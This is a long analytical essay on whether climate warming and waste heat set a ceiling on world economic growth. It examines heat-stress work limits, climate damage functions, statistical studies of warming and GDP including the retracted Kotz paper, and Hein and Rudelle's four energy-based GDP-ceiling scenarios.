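People have to slow down well before heat threatens their lives, because muscles produce heat. *Critical Assessment of the Recommended Alert Limit Curves for Occupational Heat Exposure* (Hess, Hite and colleagues, 2025) reports workplace tests in which volunteers doing physical work produced 431–462 watts, more than four times as much as a resting person. The table shows how much work the recommended limits allow people who are not used to heat. It uses wet-bulb globe temperature, an index that combines wet-bulb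 temperature with air temperature and the heat of the sun, so its numbers are not comparable with the wet-bulb limits above.

| Wet-bulb globe temperature | Work allowed per hour |
|---|---|
| 24.1°C | 60 minutes |
| 26.6°C | 45 minutes |
| 28.4°C | 30 minutes |
| 29.7°C | 15 minutes |

Each additional degree reduces working time by more than the one before. A degree of heat removes 6 minutes of work from each hour between 24.1 and 26.6°C, and nearly 12 minutes between 28.4 and 29.7°C. These reductions are safety recommendations, and many people work more than recommended because they need the money, at a slower pace or at some risk to their health.

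The Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health, estimated in 2025 that the world lost about 640 billion potential working hours to heat in 2024, along with about $1.09 trillion in income. The hours are modeled rather than taken from employers' records. Spread over roughly 3.5 billion workers, they come to about 180 hours each, nearly a tenth of a 2,000-hour working year. The lost income is only about 1% of world GDP, because heat mostly stops farm and construction work in poor countries, where an hour of labor earns little.

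### From unliveable regions to the end of growth

Hein and Rudelle base the 7 K limit partly on Sherwood and Huber's finding that some regions would become hardly habitable with that much warming. They also cite economist Richard Tol's 2018 survey of how warming affects GDP, from which they "conservatively estimate" that the economy could not grow beyond 7 K of warming. They don't show a calculation that gets this number from the survey.

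Hein and Rudelle call 7 K conservative because growth could slow or stop well before that point. A higher limit allows more growth, so finding a ceiling even at 7 K strengthens their claim that one exists. This reasoning fails if the true limit is above 7 K, so they also test 10 K in case future technology reduces the damage.

It is also doubtful that growth must stop when some regions become too hot for an unprotected human body. This starts at about 1.5 K of warming by the Penn State limits, close to the present level, and the world economy is still growing. ECMWF's *More people at risk from hazardous heat as global heat stress intensifies* (2026) describes research showing that heat stress has become more frequent, more severe and longer-lasting since about 1970, a period in which the world economy has grown several-fold. Phoenix has had heat that would kill an older person in the shade,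 and it has been one of the fastest-growing large cities in the United States for decades.

The regions most at risk also produce a small part of the world's output. South Asia and the countries around the Persian Gulf have more than a quarter of the world's people but only about 7% of its GDP at market exchange rates. If all production there ended and the rest of the world kept growing by 2% a year, world GDP would return to its old level in less than four years. A ceiling defined in terms of world GDP would therefore barely reflect even a catastrophe of this size. However, these regions could make up much more of the world economy by the time the limit matters, since India in particular is growing faster than the world average.

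### Cooling, moving and working indoors

Sherwood and Huber doubt that air conditioning could protect most of humanity. Billions of people could not afford it, it would not help outdoor workers or most livestock, and it would confine people to their homes. A power failure could be fatal within hours. ASU News' *It’s time to prepare for deadlier heat waves* (2026) lists poverty, housing conditions and outdoor work among the reasons people already go without cooling, and notes that hot nights are most dangerous for them because their bodies cannot recover.

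The cost argument is much weaker in a world near the heat limit. The warming limit matters only in Hein and Rudelle's two scenarios with a new energy source, where people have at least 165 times as much energy as in 2017 and are hundreds of times richer. If ten billion people each used one kilowatt of electricity for cooling, day and night, the total would be 10 TW. That is about half of the world's energy use in 2017, but only 0.3% of energy use in the smaller of the two scenarios. Without a new source, the same cooling would take 44% of the lower renewable limit, and many people might have no cooling.

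Much of the economy could also continue indoors. Factories, offices and data centers already operate in air-conditioned buildings, and machines could do more of the farming, building and mining. Machines need cooling too, but they can run at temperatures that would kill a person. *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* notes that a single temperature threshold can overstate the risk because people already use technology to live in harsh climates.

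Crops, forests and fisheries are harder to protect. If heat ruined harvests, food would become scarce and expensive, as in Murphy's argument about necessities. A society with abundant energy could grow much of its food in cooled buildings, but it would need them on an enormous scale, and they could not replace whole ecosystems.

People could also adapt by moving, and Hein and Rudelle's longer scenarios would give them centuries to do so. But if two billion people left the hottest regions over a century, an average of 20 million would have to move every year. By comparison, only about 300 million people now live outside the country where they were born. Governments also restrict migration, and large movements of people could cause conflicts that damage economies far from the heat.

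### The case that growth would stop earlier

Other kinds of climate damage may stop growth before warming reaches 7 K. Hein and Rudelle cite estimates that warming beyond 5 K could threaten human civilization and that about 90% of species might die out at 6 K. They also mention rising seas and worse natural disasters, and note that rapid warming would leave less time to adapt. If several of these happened together, the total damage could be much larger than the sum of separate estimates. For example, a country coping with failed harvests and flooded ports would have less money for cooling.

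Sherwood and Huber argue that economic models underestimate such damage. When they wrote, the models typically put the cost of 10 K of warming at 10–30% of world GDP, which Sherwood and Huber likened to returning to the economic conditions of about two decades earlier. They found so small a loss hard to reconcile with losing nearly half of the world's habitable land. This mismatch is a good reason to distrust the percentages, but it does not show how much warming would end growth. Estimates of that limit based on economic damage instead of the body's limits can be as low as 3 to 5 K.

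The limit could be even lower because waste heat is distributed differently from greenhouse warming. Sherwood and Huber's 0.75°C per kelvin applies to greenhouse warming, which is strongest near the poles, where few people live. Steiglechner's simulations showed that waste heat warms industrial regions most. If people kept producing it where they live, many cities could become dangerously hot while average global warming was still well below 7 K.

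## Deriving a growth-stopping temperature from damage functions

A damage function is a formula that gives the economic loss for each amount of global warming. Chuard, Rudelle and de Temmerman (2021) used this approach in *Too hot to grow* to estimate that growth would end at 3 to 5 K of warming. Hein and Rudelle's 7 K limit, published a year earlier, was not derived from a damage function. The 2021 estimate depends on the assumption that a hotter climate keeps reducing growth year after year, even if the temperature has stopped rising. Several recent studies dispute this assumption.

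### Two ways to estimate the damage

Science Media Center Germany's fact sheet *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026) lists economic harms from warming, including damaged infrastructure, smaller harvests, illness, slower work and higher demand for cooling, along with indirect effects such as disrupted supply chains and more expensive insurance. Warming also brings some gains, including lower heating bills and fewer deaths from cold. Some costs, such as extra cooling, last as long as the climate stays warm. Others, such as moving a business away from a rising sea, occur once, while the climate is changing.

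One way to build a damage function is to estimate each kind of loss separately and add them up. This shows where the total comes from, but it leaves out any loss that nobody has managed to estimate. In an MIT explainer, the researcher Jennifer Morris gives biodiversity, crime and migration as examples. She thinks migration caused by mass famine could have a very large effect.

The other way is statistical. Researchers compare a country's growth in unusually warm years with its growth in cooler years, and project the difference onto a warmer future. This can capture effects of warming that nobody thought to list. However, past weather provides little evidence about large temperature changes. According to Chuard and colleagues, about 95% of past yearly temperature variations were smaller than 1 K. One warm year also gives people much less time to adapt than a century of gradual warming does.

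*Reconciling widely varying estimates of the global economic impacts from climate change* (Morris, Rose and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods, finds that statistical models give much higher losses, and calls for more research into why. *Projecting and reducing the global economic impacts of climate change* (Dwortzan, 2025) mentions two recent studies whose loss estimates for the same amount of warming ranged from 3% to 60% of world GDP.

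One reason may be how long each study assumes the harm lasts. Chepeliev, van der Mensbrugghe and Vandyck (2026), in *Economy-wide and international spillovers of the economic impacts of climate change*, put one estimate of each kind into the same model of world trade, and both gave a loss of about 0.4–0.6% of world GDP by 2050. The statistical estimate they used treats the effect of warming as temporary. They note that most other statistical studies find much larger losses, often above 5–10% at 2 K.

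### How the shape of the curve decides the loss

The best-known damage function comes from DICE, a model of the climate and the economy that William Nordhaus first published in the early 1990s. In the 2008 version, the share of output left after damage is

1 ÷ [1 + (T/20.46)²]

where T is the warming in kelvins. Because the formula squares the warming, doubling the warming roughly quadruples the loss. Nordhaus's estimates from 2017, as the Council on Foreign Relations gives them, follow this pattern, with a loss of 2.1% at 3 K and 8.5% at 6 K.

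A squared term produces small losses even in a barely habitable climate. By the formula above, the economy loses half its output only at about 20 K of warming. Dietz and Stern (2014), in *Endogenous growth, convexity of damages and climate risk*, put this point at about 18 K with standard DICE values and call that result implausible.

Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, kept the DICE formula for mild warming but added a term that rises much faster:

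1 ÷ [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754]

Weitzman chose the new numbers to produce a 50% loss at 6 K and a 99% loss at 12 K. He thought 6 K was about as much warming as people can imagine, and experts in one survey expected three out of five major tipping points, such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, by that point. He based the 12 K figure mainly on Sherwood and Huber's finding that over half of today's population would then live where heat could kill within hours. He acknowledged that there was little evidence for any such curve, writing that "all damage functions are made up".

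Dietz and Stern chose a 50% loss at 4 K instead, because the world might have passed several tipping points at that temperature. The table compares the losses, and its last column keeps Weitzman's exponent of 6.754 but rescales his formula to give a 50% loss at 4 K.

| Warming | DICE (2008) | Weitzman | Dietz and Stern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 K | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 3 K | 2% | 3% | 14% |
| 4 K | 4% | 9% | 50% |
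| 6 K | 8% | 50% | 94% |
| 7 K | 10% | 73% | 98% |
| 12 K | 26% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The three curves differ by only about one percentage point at 2 K, far too little to detect in economic data, but at 7 K they range from a mild setback to near-total collapse. Evidence from the warming so far therefore can't show which curve is right, and the estimated loss at high temperatures depends almost entirely on the numbers the modeler picks.

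### Why a level damage does not stop growth

All three curves describe a level damage, which removes a share D of the output in each year:

GDP = GDP without warming × (1 − D)

D depends only on the current temperature, so if the temperature stabilizes, D stays constant and GDP grows at its old rate from a lower base. With 2% growth, the economy makes up the 10% loss at 7 K on the DICE curve in about five years. It makes up the 73% loss on Weitzman's curve in 66 years, and his 99% loss at 12 K in about 230 years. In Weitzman's own calculation, consumption also drops once, 150 years from now, and then continues to grow 2% a year.

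So damage to the level of output can be catastrophic without creating a ceiling, though it can shrink the economy for a while. On Weitzman's curve, warming from 6 to 7 K reduces output by 46%. If that took 20 years, damage would reduce output by about 3% a year, more than 2% annual growth could offset. The decline would end when the warming stopped. However, warming that economic activity itself causes could create a ceiling, because waste heat from using more energy could eventually destroy more output than the extra energy produces.

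A growth damage, d, reduces the growth rate instead. If g is the growth rate without warming, then

GDP next year = GDP this year × (1 + g − d)

When warming lowers the growth rate, losses compound. Even at a constant temperature, cutting annual growth by 0.3 percentage points leaves GDP 26% lower after one century, and 45% lower after two, than it would be without the damage. Growth stops at the temperature where the damage d equals the baseline growth rate g, and the economy shrinks in every year that is hotter than that.

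Dietz and Stern explain how warming could have such lasting effects. In DICE, long-run growth comes from a growing workforce and from technology that improves at a preset rate. Warming affects neither, so it can slow growth only by leaving people with less to invest, an effect Dietz and Stern expect to be weak. In one of their versions of the model, part of the damage destroys capital, such as factories and roads. Firms learn by investing, so the economy loses knowledge along with the capital. In another version, warming reduces productivity directly. In both versions, damage in one year also lowers output in later years.

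### Joining two straight lines

In a study published by the think tank Zenon Research, Chuard and colleagues asked whether growth damage could push the whole world into a lasting recession. They started with projections by Marshall Burke and co-authors, who extrapolated from the temperature and growth records of 165 countries between 1960 and 2010. Growth damage that rises linearly with warming reproduces these projections well.

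Chuard and colleagues did not trust this line at extreme temperatures because it gives a GDP loss of only around 60% at 12 K of warming, when most of the Earth would be uninhabitable. For high temperatures, they used Weitzman's curve in one version of their model and Dietz and Stern's in the other. They found that the part of each curve where losses exceed 50% also fits a straight line, with a different slope.

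Joining the two lines directly did not reproduce the original studies well enough, so Chuard and colleagues added a connecting segment one degree long, centered on the temperature where the two damage functions cross. They call the start of this segment, where damage begins to rise steeply, the breakpoint. It lies at 5.2 K in the Weitzman version and 3.1 K in the Dietz and Stern version.

They then applied both versions to three standard scenarios for the economy and emissions.

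| Scenario | Warming in 2100 | Weitzman version | Dietz and Stern version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9, strong emission cuts | Probably below 1.5 K | Growth lower by a few tenths of a point | The same |
| SSP4-3.4, moderate cuts | About 2 K | Growth of 0.3% in 2100 instead of 0.6% | The same |
| SSP3-7.0, no new cuts | 4 K | Growth of 0.2% in 2100 | Recession from about 2075, with GDP falling 3% a year in 2100 |

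In the Weitzman version, a recession could still begin in the first half of the next century if warming continued. Chuard and colleagues describe these results as a simplified exploration rather than a forecast.

### Why the baseline growth rate matters so much

In the moderate scenario, growth falls from 0.6% to 0.3% at about 2 K of warming, so each kelvin lowers annual growth by about 0.15 percentage points. If damage kept rising along this first straight line, growth would stop at 0.6 ÷ 0.15 = 4 K. The temperature would be very different for an economy that would otherwise grow faster.

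| Growth without warming | Warming at which growth ends |
|---|---|
| 0.6% a year | 4 K |
| 1% | 6.7 K |
| 1.5% | 10 K |
| 2% | 13 K |
| 3% | 20 K |

Chuard and colleagues used scenarios in which world growth slows from about 3% a year in recent decades to between 0.62% and 1.50% in 2100. On the first line alone, those 2100 rates give a limit of about 4 to 10 K. Hein and Rudelle's 7 K is in the middle of that range and corresponds to baseline growth of about 1%. An economy approaching a ceiling of several thousand times its 2017 size might well be growing faster than 1% a year, in which case 7 K would be too low.

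The choice has a large effect on the ceiling. If greenhouse gases cause 2 K of warming, a limit of 3 K leaves room for 1 K of warming from waste heat, while a limit of 13 K leaves room for 11 K. With unlimited clean energy, Hein and Rudelle's formula gives a GDP ceiling more than 30 times higher for the 13 K limit than for the 3 K limit.

Newer research supports damage of roughly this size at moderate warming. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, November 2026) uses daily temperatures in 1,659 regions. It finds that allowing for seasonal differences in warming lowers projected mid-century growth by a further 0.052 percentage points a year, about 16% of the damage estimated without this correction. This implies total damage of nearly 0.4 points a year, close to the 0.3 points that Chuard and colleagues' line gives at 2 K. But this estimate is also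 based on how growth responds to unexpected weather, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a permanently warmer climate.

Beyond the breakpoint, the baseline growth rate has little effect on the temperature at which growth stops. In the scenario without new emission cuts, GDP in 2100 grows 0.2% in the Weitzman version and shrinks 3% in the Dietz and Stern version, at the same temperature. The first line gives a damage of 0.6 points at 4 K, so growth without warming must be about 0.8%, and the damage in the Dietz and Stern version must be about 3.8 points. Damage in that version therefore rises from about 0.5 to 3.8 points in less than one degree. An economy with 0.6% baseline growth stops growing just above 3.1 K, and one with 2% stops at about 3.5 K, compared with 4 and 13 K on the first line. The claim that growth ends soon after 3 K thus depends on the steep segment being real.

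### Whether the breakpoints are real

The exact breakpoints are a product of the method. The connecting segment is one degree long and centered on the crossing, so the crossings must lie at about 3.6 and 5.7 K. A two-degree segment would move the breakpoints to 2.6 and 4.7 K without any change in the climate or the economy.

Converting level damage into growth damage is a more serious problem. On Dietz and Stern's curve, warming from 4 to 5 K reduces output from 50% to about 18% of what it would be without warming. This reduces output by about 4% a year if the warming takes 25 years, or 2% a year if it takes 50. The yearly damage therefore depends on how fast the planet warms as well as on how warm it is, and it falls to zero when the temperature stabilizes. Chuard and colleagues' formula makes the yearly damage depend on temperature alone, so the economy keeps shrinking at a constant 5 K,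 which neither Weitzman's curve nor Dietz and Stern's implies by itself.

Weitzman's percentages also cover more than GDP, because they express all the harm from warming, including harm to ecosystems, as an equivalent loss of consumption. That loss could reach half of consumption while GDP fell by much less, so using his curve to calibrate GDP growth could overstate the damage to GDP.

Chuard and colleagues defend the breakpoints by noting that they fall in the range where abrupt, irreversible climate changes become likely. This agreement provides little independent support because it is partly built into the damage functions. Dietz and Stern chose their 50% loss at 4 K because of possible tipping points, and Weitzman also mentions tipping points when he discusses 6 K.

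The summary of *Too hot to grow* describes the threshold as the point where heat stress cancels growth, but the model's only temperature variable is the global average, so it doesn't represent heat stress directly. Heat stress affects the result mainly through Weitzman's 12 K point, which comes from the same Sherwood and Huber paper that Hein and Rudelle used for their 7 K limit. The two limits therefore share some evidence.

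It is still reasonable to expect damage to accelerate at some point, because ice sheets can collapse and crops can fail abruptly, and a smooth curve fitted to mild weather would miss this. Chuard and colleagues show what would follow if damage did accelerate and its effects on growth were permanent, but they don't establish that the acceleration happens at 3.1 or 5.2 K.

### Whether warming slows growth permanently

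Until recently, most estimates of the economic damage from warming fell into two groups, according to *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?* (Nath, Ramey and Klenow, 2025). Estimates in the DICE tradition put the loss by 2099 at 2–3% of world GDP if nobody cuts emissions. Those that follow Burke and co-authors put it at 20–30%, because they assume that a permanently higher temperature permanently changes a country's growth rate.

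That assumption leads to strange results for cold countries, where past warm years tended to raise growth. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares six damage functions, two of which act on growth. Under those two, warming can raise the GDP of countries such as Mongolia, Iceland and Finland to thousands of times its baseline level. To keep the calculation usable, the analysis caps any country's gain at 500%. The need for such a cap suggests that the growth effects can't continue forever, at least not in individual countries.

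Nath and colleagues offer an explanation based on the spread of technology. In their model, a country's technology depends partly on what it had before and partly on the most advanced technology in the world, the frontier:

technology this year ∝ local effort × (own technology last year)^(1−ω) × (frontier technology last year)^ω

The parameter ω measures how much a country builds on foreign technology. If ω is zero, each country relies only on its own innovation, and heat that hampers this innovation can slow its growth permanently. If ω is above zero, an affected country falls behind the frontier and stays permanently poorer, but it eventually grows as fast as the frontier again.

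History fits the second case better. Income differences between countries tend to last, while differences in growth rates tend to fade. Countries at the frontier grow at similar rates, regardless of how many patents each produces.

Nath and colleagues then used data for 1960 to 2019 to estimate how long the effects of heat last. In a country with an average temperature of 25°C, an unexpected 1°C rise lowers GDP by about 1% that year, and the loss is slightly larger five years later. The loss persists partly because about 40% of the temperature rise remains the next year and 20% after five years. They project that 3.7 K of warming would reduce world GDP by 8–13% in 2099.

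The choice of assumption matters most in hot regions. Nath and colleagues project a loss of 21% for sub-Saharan Africa. The loss would be 5% if heat affected only the current year's output, and 88% if it affected growth permanently.

Other researchers have also found that lasting warming changes the level of GDP but not its long-run growth. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) reviews some of this work. The question isn't settled, since Nath and colleagues list several studies whose authors interpret their results as permanent growth effects.

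If Nath and colleagues are right, damage of the kind they measure may not end world growth at any temperature. But their argument is mainly about countries falling behind the frontier, while a ceiling on world GDP depends on the frontier itself. If heat slowed innovation everywhere, there would be no unaffected country to catch up with, and world growth could slow permanently. Allowing for this possibility adds nearly one percentage point to their estimated loss by 2099, but they have no direct evidence about it. Most frontier research is done indoors in rich countries, so heat alone seems unlikely to stop it, though disasters, migration and the cost of adaptation could still draw people and money away from research.

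### Larger estimates from global temperature

The studies above compare countries in years when their own weather was unusual, so they can miss harm that affects every country at once. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) instead measures how world GDP responds when the whole planet is unusually warm. The January 2026 revision concludes that 1 K of permanent warming reduces world GDP by more than 20%, compared with 1–3% in earlier work.

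Bilal and Känzig use two datasets, one covering 173 countries since 1960 and the other 43 countries since 1860. After an unexpected 1 K rise in global temperature, world GDP per person falls by 14% within six years in the first dataset and by 18% within five years in the second. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 6–22% and 6–30%. The warming partly fades during this time, so they scale the results up to estimate the effect of permanent warming.

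Their explanation is that global temperature, especially that of the oceans, predicts droughts, heatwaves, strong winds and heavy rain much better than local temperature does. These extremes account for about half of the estimated effect. The cause of the rest is less clear.

If the planet reaches 3 K above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100, Bilal and Känzig project that GDP per person will be 53% lower than it would have been without further warming (confidence interval 29–77%). They deliberately model this loss as a level effect. With 2% baseline growth, GDP per person would still be about twice its 2024 level in 2100, and it would keep growing if the temperature stabilized. Even if each further 2 K of warming caused another 53% reduction, the total loss at 7 K would be about 90%, which 2% growth could make up in about 115 years. So even one of the largest recent estimates doesn't imply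 a growth-stopping temperature.

*Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming* (Neal, Newell and Pitman, 2025) shows more directly how the assumption about growth affects the result. It adds global weather to three established statistical models, those of Burke et al., Kotz et al. and Kahn et al. The table gives the median loss of world GDP per person in 2100 in a high-emissions scenario, relative to a low-emissions one.

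| Original model | Loss with local weather only | Loss with global weather added | When warming affects growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke | 28% | 86% | For as long as the climate stays warm |
| Kotz | 11% | 40% | While the climate is changing and for some years after |
| Kahn | 4% | 19% | While the weather differs from its average over recent decades |

The Kotz and Kahn models assume that people can eventually adapt fully to any stable climate, so they rule out a growth-stopping temperature in advance, however large the losses during the transition. The Burke model allows one. A loss of 86% spread over 75 years lowers growth by about 2.6 percentage points a year on average. This exceeds the late-century growth rates in the standard scenarios, so world GDP would probably be shrinking before 2100. *New UNSW research reveals dramatically higher loss of GDP under 4°C warming* (Darnell) associates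 the high-emissions results with 4 K of warming, so growth in the Burke model would end somewhere below 4 K.

Neal and colleagues suggest that global weather matters because of trade. A country with a poor harvest can usually import food, but not if harvests fail in many countries at once. This is plausible, although other evidence suggests that trade explains only part of the effect. In Chepeliev and colleagues' trade model, spillovers between countries increase the total welfare loss by only 1–6%. That model covers modest warming up to 2050 and lets firms switch suppliers, so it may understate spillovers in a severe crisis. Bilal and Känzig also found no evidence that trade alone could explain the gap between their estimate and earlier ones.

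### A retraction, and the limits of historical data

The Kotz model comes from *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Kotz, Levermann and Wenz published in *Nature* in 2024. It quickly became influential. According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*, a network of central banks and financial supervisors had just based its new climate damage estimates on the paper when critics challenged it.

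One group of critics found that the results depended heavily on faulty data for a single country, Uzbekistan. Another argued that Kotz and co-authors had treated neighboring regions as more independent than they are, which made the results look too certain. According to Retraction Watch (2025), Kotz and co-authors broadly agreed with the criticisms. They released a revised analysis in August 2025, but *Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction. They retracted the paper that December and planned to submit a new version, according to *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) from PIK, the Potsdam institute where they work.

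Schneider (2026), in *The Global Geography of Long-Term Projected Macroeconomic Damages from Chronic Physical Risk*, reports that removing the Uzbek data lowered the main projected loss only from 19% to 17%. Neal and colleagues used the Kotz equation with separate, national data, so the Uzbek error does not affect their results. The retraction has little bearing on the ceiling, because the Kotz model never implied that growth would stop, but it does illustrate how sensitive such estimates can be to a few observations.

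In *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, Curtin and Burgess argue that this is a general problem. They tested the models of Burke, Kahn, and Bilal and Känzig. In a summary of the work, Curtin reports that removing 6 of more than 6,000 observations from the Burke data reduces the estimated effect by about a quarter. Rwanda's genocide happened in a hot year, and Armenia's economy collapsed in a cold year after the fall of the Soviet Union. A model that pools all countries uses such events to estimate how heat affects growth everywhere.

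The Bilal and Känzig estimate may also be fragile. Their November 2024 version put the loss at 12% per kelvin, little more than half the current figure. Curtin reports that the results from the dataset starting in 1960 are sensitive to El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that changes weather around the world. Bilal and Känzig say their estimates change little when they exclude El Niño. The results from the longer dataset are more robust in Curtin and Burgess's tests, but that dataset omits many of the countries most vulnerable to climate change.

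Curtin and Burgess think the cost of warming is too uncertain to measure reliably from historical data, partly because the effect of heat changes as countries grow richer and adapt. They don't conclude that warming is harmless. The uncertainty is a particular problem for estimating a GDP ceiling, because the statistical models extrapolate from recent economies and yearly temperature changes that are mostly below 1 K, while Hein and Rudelle's heat limit applies to a world several kelvins warmer, with an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger.

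## Combining the limits into extreme scenarios

Renewable supply, greenhouse warming and the warming limit all have wide ranges of defensible values, and nobody knows whether a new energy source will become practical. Hein and Rudelle therefore calculate four ceilings instead of one. They use values from the ends of these ranges and assign no probabilities, because they want to explore what is possible rather than find the most likely outcome. Their scenarios form a two-by-two table, a format that is common in business and policy planning but has some well-known faults.

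### How planners build a two-by-two table

The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous in the early 1970s, when its managers worked through a possible disruption of the oil supply before the 1973 embargo. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) illustrates the method with a simplified version of Shell's problem. It has two axes, whether the oil exporters act together and whether their region is at peace, which give four combinations. In one, war breaks out and the united exporters impose an embargo. In another, the exporters are divided, peace holds and the economy grows.

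*N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a standard procedure by Wright and Cairns. A group lists the forces that could shape the future, sorts them into clusters and defines two extreme but plausible outcomes for each cluster. It then ranks the clusters by how much they matter and how uncertain they are. The top two clusters become the axes, and the group writes a story for each of the four combinations of their outcomes. For the GDP ceiling, a calculation replaces each story.

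According to Abdelwahed and co-authors, a good scenario is plausible, internally consistent, and relevant to the decision at hand, and it challenges conventional expectations. A plausible scenario could happen but need not be likely. A scenario in which an embargo stays in force after the exporters have split, for example, would be inconsistent. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure rather than being variations on one story.

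### The four scenarios

Hein and Rudelle's first axis is how well the world cuts emissions and switches to renewables. For poor mitigation, they assume 5 K of greenhouse warming, in line with pessimistic climate projections, and 200,000 TWh of renewable energy a year. For strong mitigation, they assume that the world meets its 2 K goal and collects 1 million TWh a year. The second axis is whether a new carbon-neutral source becomes available at scale. If it does, people can use it until waste heat brings total warming to 7 K.

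| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | Poor | Strong | Poor | Strong |
| New source | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Greenhouse warming | 5 K | 2 K | 5 K | 2 K |
| Headroom used | None | None | 2 K | 5 K |
| Renewables (TWh a year) | 200,000 | 1 million | 200,000 | 1 million |
| New source (TWh a year) | 0 | 0 | 26.6 million | 66.5 million |
| Energy use relative to 2017 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 165 | 417 |
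| **GDP ceiling relative to 2017** | **1.3** | **14** | **1,784** | **7,003** |

For scenario 1, dividing 200,000 TWh by the 162,000 TWh of 2017 gives 1.23. Raising this to the power 1.48 gives 1.37, and multiplying by 0.928 gives 1.27.

In scenario 4, the headroom is 5 K. Dividing by 114 K gives waste heat equal to 4.4% of sunlight, or 66.5 million TWh a year. Adding 1 million TWh of renewables brings the total to 417 times the energy use of 2017, which the energy-GDP curve converts to a ceiling of 7,003. (This uses about 1.517 billion TWh for sunlight, the value that reproduces the published results. The rounded 1.5 billion gives 6,887, and 1,755 for scenario 3.)

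### What drives each ceiling

A new energy source raises the ceiling about 1,400-fold if mitigation is poor and 510-fold if it is strong. Mitigation has a much smaller effect, for reasons that depend on whether there is a new energy source.

Without a new energy source, the formula has no heat term, so greenhouse warming doesn't affect the ceiling. The ceiling is 11 times higher in scenario 2 than in scenario 1 only because renewables supply five times as much energy (5 to the power 1.48 is about 11). With a new source, renewables supply less than 2% of the energy. The ceiling in scenario 4 is 3.9 times the ceiling in scenario 3 almost entirely because the headroom is 5 K instead of 2 K.

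The mitigation axis thus combines two inputs, and only one of them matters much in any scenario. Separating them gives eight cases.

| Greenhouse warming | Renewables (TWh a year) | Ceiling without a new source | Ceiling with a new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 K | 200,000 | 1.3 | 1,784 |
| 5 K | 1 million | 14 | 1,864 |
| 2 K | 200,000 | 1.3 | 6,879 |
| 2 K | 1 million | 14 | 7,003 |

With a new energy source, five times as much renewable energy raises the ceiling on the world economy by 4.5% after 5 K of greenhouse warming and by 1.8% after 2 K.

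Hein and Rudelle write that they treat the renewable limit and greenhouse warming as independent variables, yet they always pair low renewables with high warming. They may mean only that neither is used to calculate the other, which is true. But if the two can vary independently, other pairings are possible too. The world could burn fossil fuels until it warmed by 5 K and later cover huge areas with solar panels. It could also limit warming to 2 K by using energy sparingly, and keep most of its land for farming and nature.

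Leaving out these cases hardly affects the range of results, since their ceilings equal or nearly equal those of the original four. Without them, though, readers might misread the table as showing that cutting emissions raises the ceiling 11-fold in a world without fusion. In the formula, the whole increase comes from renewable supply. Cutting emissions would surely help such a world by reducing climate damage, but the formula leaves this benefit out.

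### Changing the warming limit

All four scenarios use a limit of 7 K, although estimates based on economic damage can be much lower. For the two scenarios with a new source, the table shows results recalculated under other limits, including 5.2 K, the higher of the two breakpoints in the Zenon Research study.

| Warming limit | Scenario 3 (5 K of greenhouse warming) | Scenario 4 (2 K of greenhouse warming) |
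|---|---|---|
| 3 K | Already past the limit | 700 |
| 5 K | 1.3 | 3,300 |
| 5.2 K | 65 | 3,700 |
| 7 K | 1,784 | 7,003 |
| 10 K | 6,900 | 13,900 |

The heat term depends only on the difference between the temperature limit and greenhouse warming. A 10 K limit after 5 K of greenhouse warming leaves 5 K, the same as a 7 K limit after 2 K, so scenario 3 with the higher limit nearly reaches scenario 4's original ceiling. Hein and Rudelle call the 10 K case a "dark variation" because a world that aimed for 10 K would run a much higher risk of economic collapse on the way.

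At a limit of 5 K, scenario 3 leaves no room for further warming, so its ceiling falls to the 1.3 that renewables support. The ceiling is very sensitive to the limit near this point. Raising the limit by 0.2 K increases the ceiling from 1.3 to 65, and no method can measure to within 0.2 K the temperature at which growth stops.

The benefit of cutting emissions also depends on the limit. Scenario 4's ceiling is only twice as high as scenario 3's at a 10 K limit, but 56 times as high at 5.2 K and about 2,600 times as high at 5 K. Hein and Rudelle call the effect of mitigation "comparatively small" next to that of a new energy source. This is true at 7 K, but at 5 K a new source is worthless without strong mitigation.

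The formula gives no ceiling for scenario 3 when the limit is 3 K, because the headroom is negative. In scenario 1, it still gives a ceiling of 1.3, even though greenhouse warming has passed the temperature at which growth is assumed to end. A consistent calculation would need a model of growth and emissions over time to find how large the economy was when warming passed 3 K.

### Whether these are the right axes

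Wright and Cairns choose scenario axes by impact and uncertainty. To rank Hein and Rudelle's inputs by impact, we can vary each one across the range given by the evidence, hold the others at their strong-mitigation values, and divide the highest resulting ceiling by the lowest. The table shows these ratios.

| Input | Range | Effect with a new source | Effect without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-GDP exponent | 1 to 1.91 | 250-fold | 5-fold |
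| Warming limit | 3 to 10 K | 20-fold | None |
| Warming constant C | 103 to 260 K | 4-fold | None |
| Greenhouse warming | 2 to 5 K | 4-fold | None |
| Renewable limit | 200,000 to 1 million TWh | 2% | 11-fold |

The availability of a new source should be one axis because it has a 510-fold effect. The exponent has the second-largest effect and is also very uncertain. Using it as the other axis would show how heavily the ceiling depends on GDP per unit of energy, which can't be seen in the published scenarios because they all use an exponent of 1.48.

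Mitigation has a different advantage in that governments can influence it now. Hein and Rudelle want to show that today's emissions could restrict how much future generations benefit from fusion, so greenhouse warming is the right input for them. A table showing the full range of possible ceilings needs different axes. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) raises the general question of whether to design scenarios for a specific decision.

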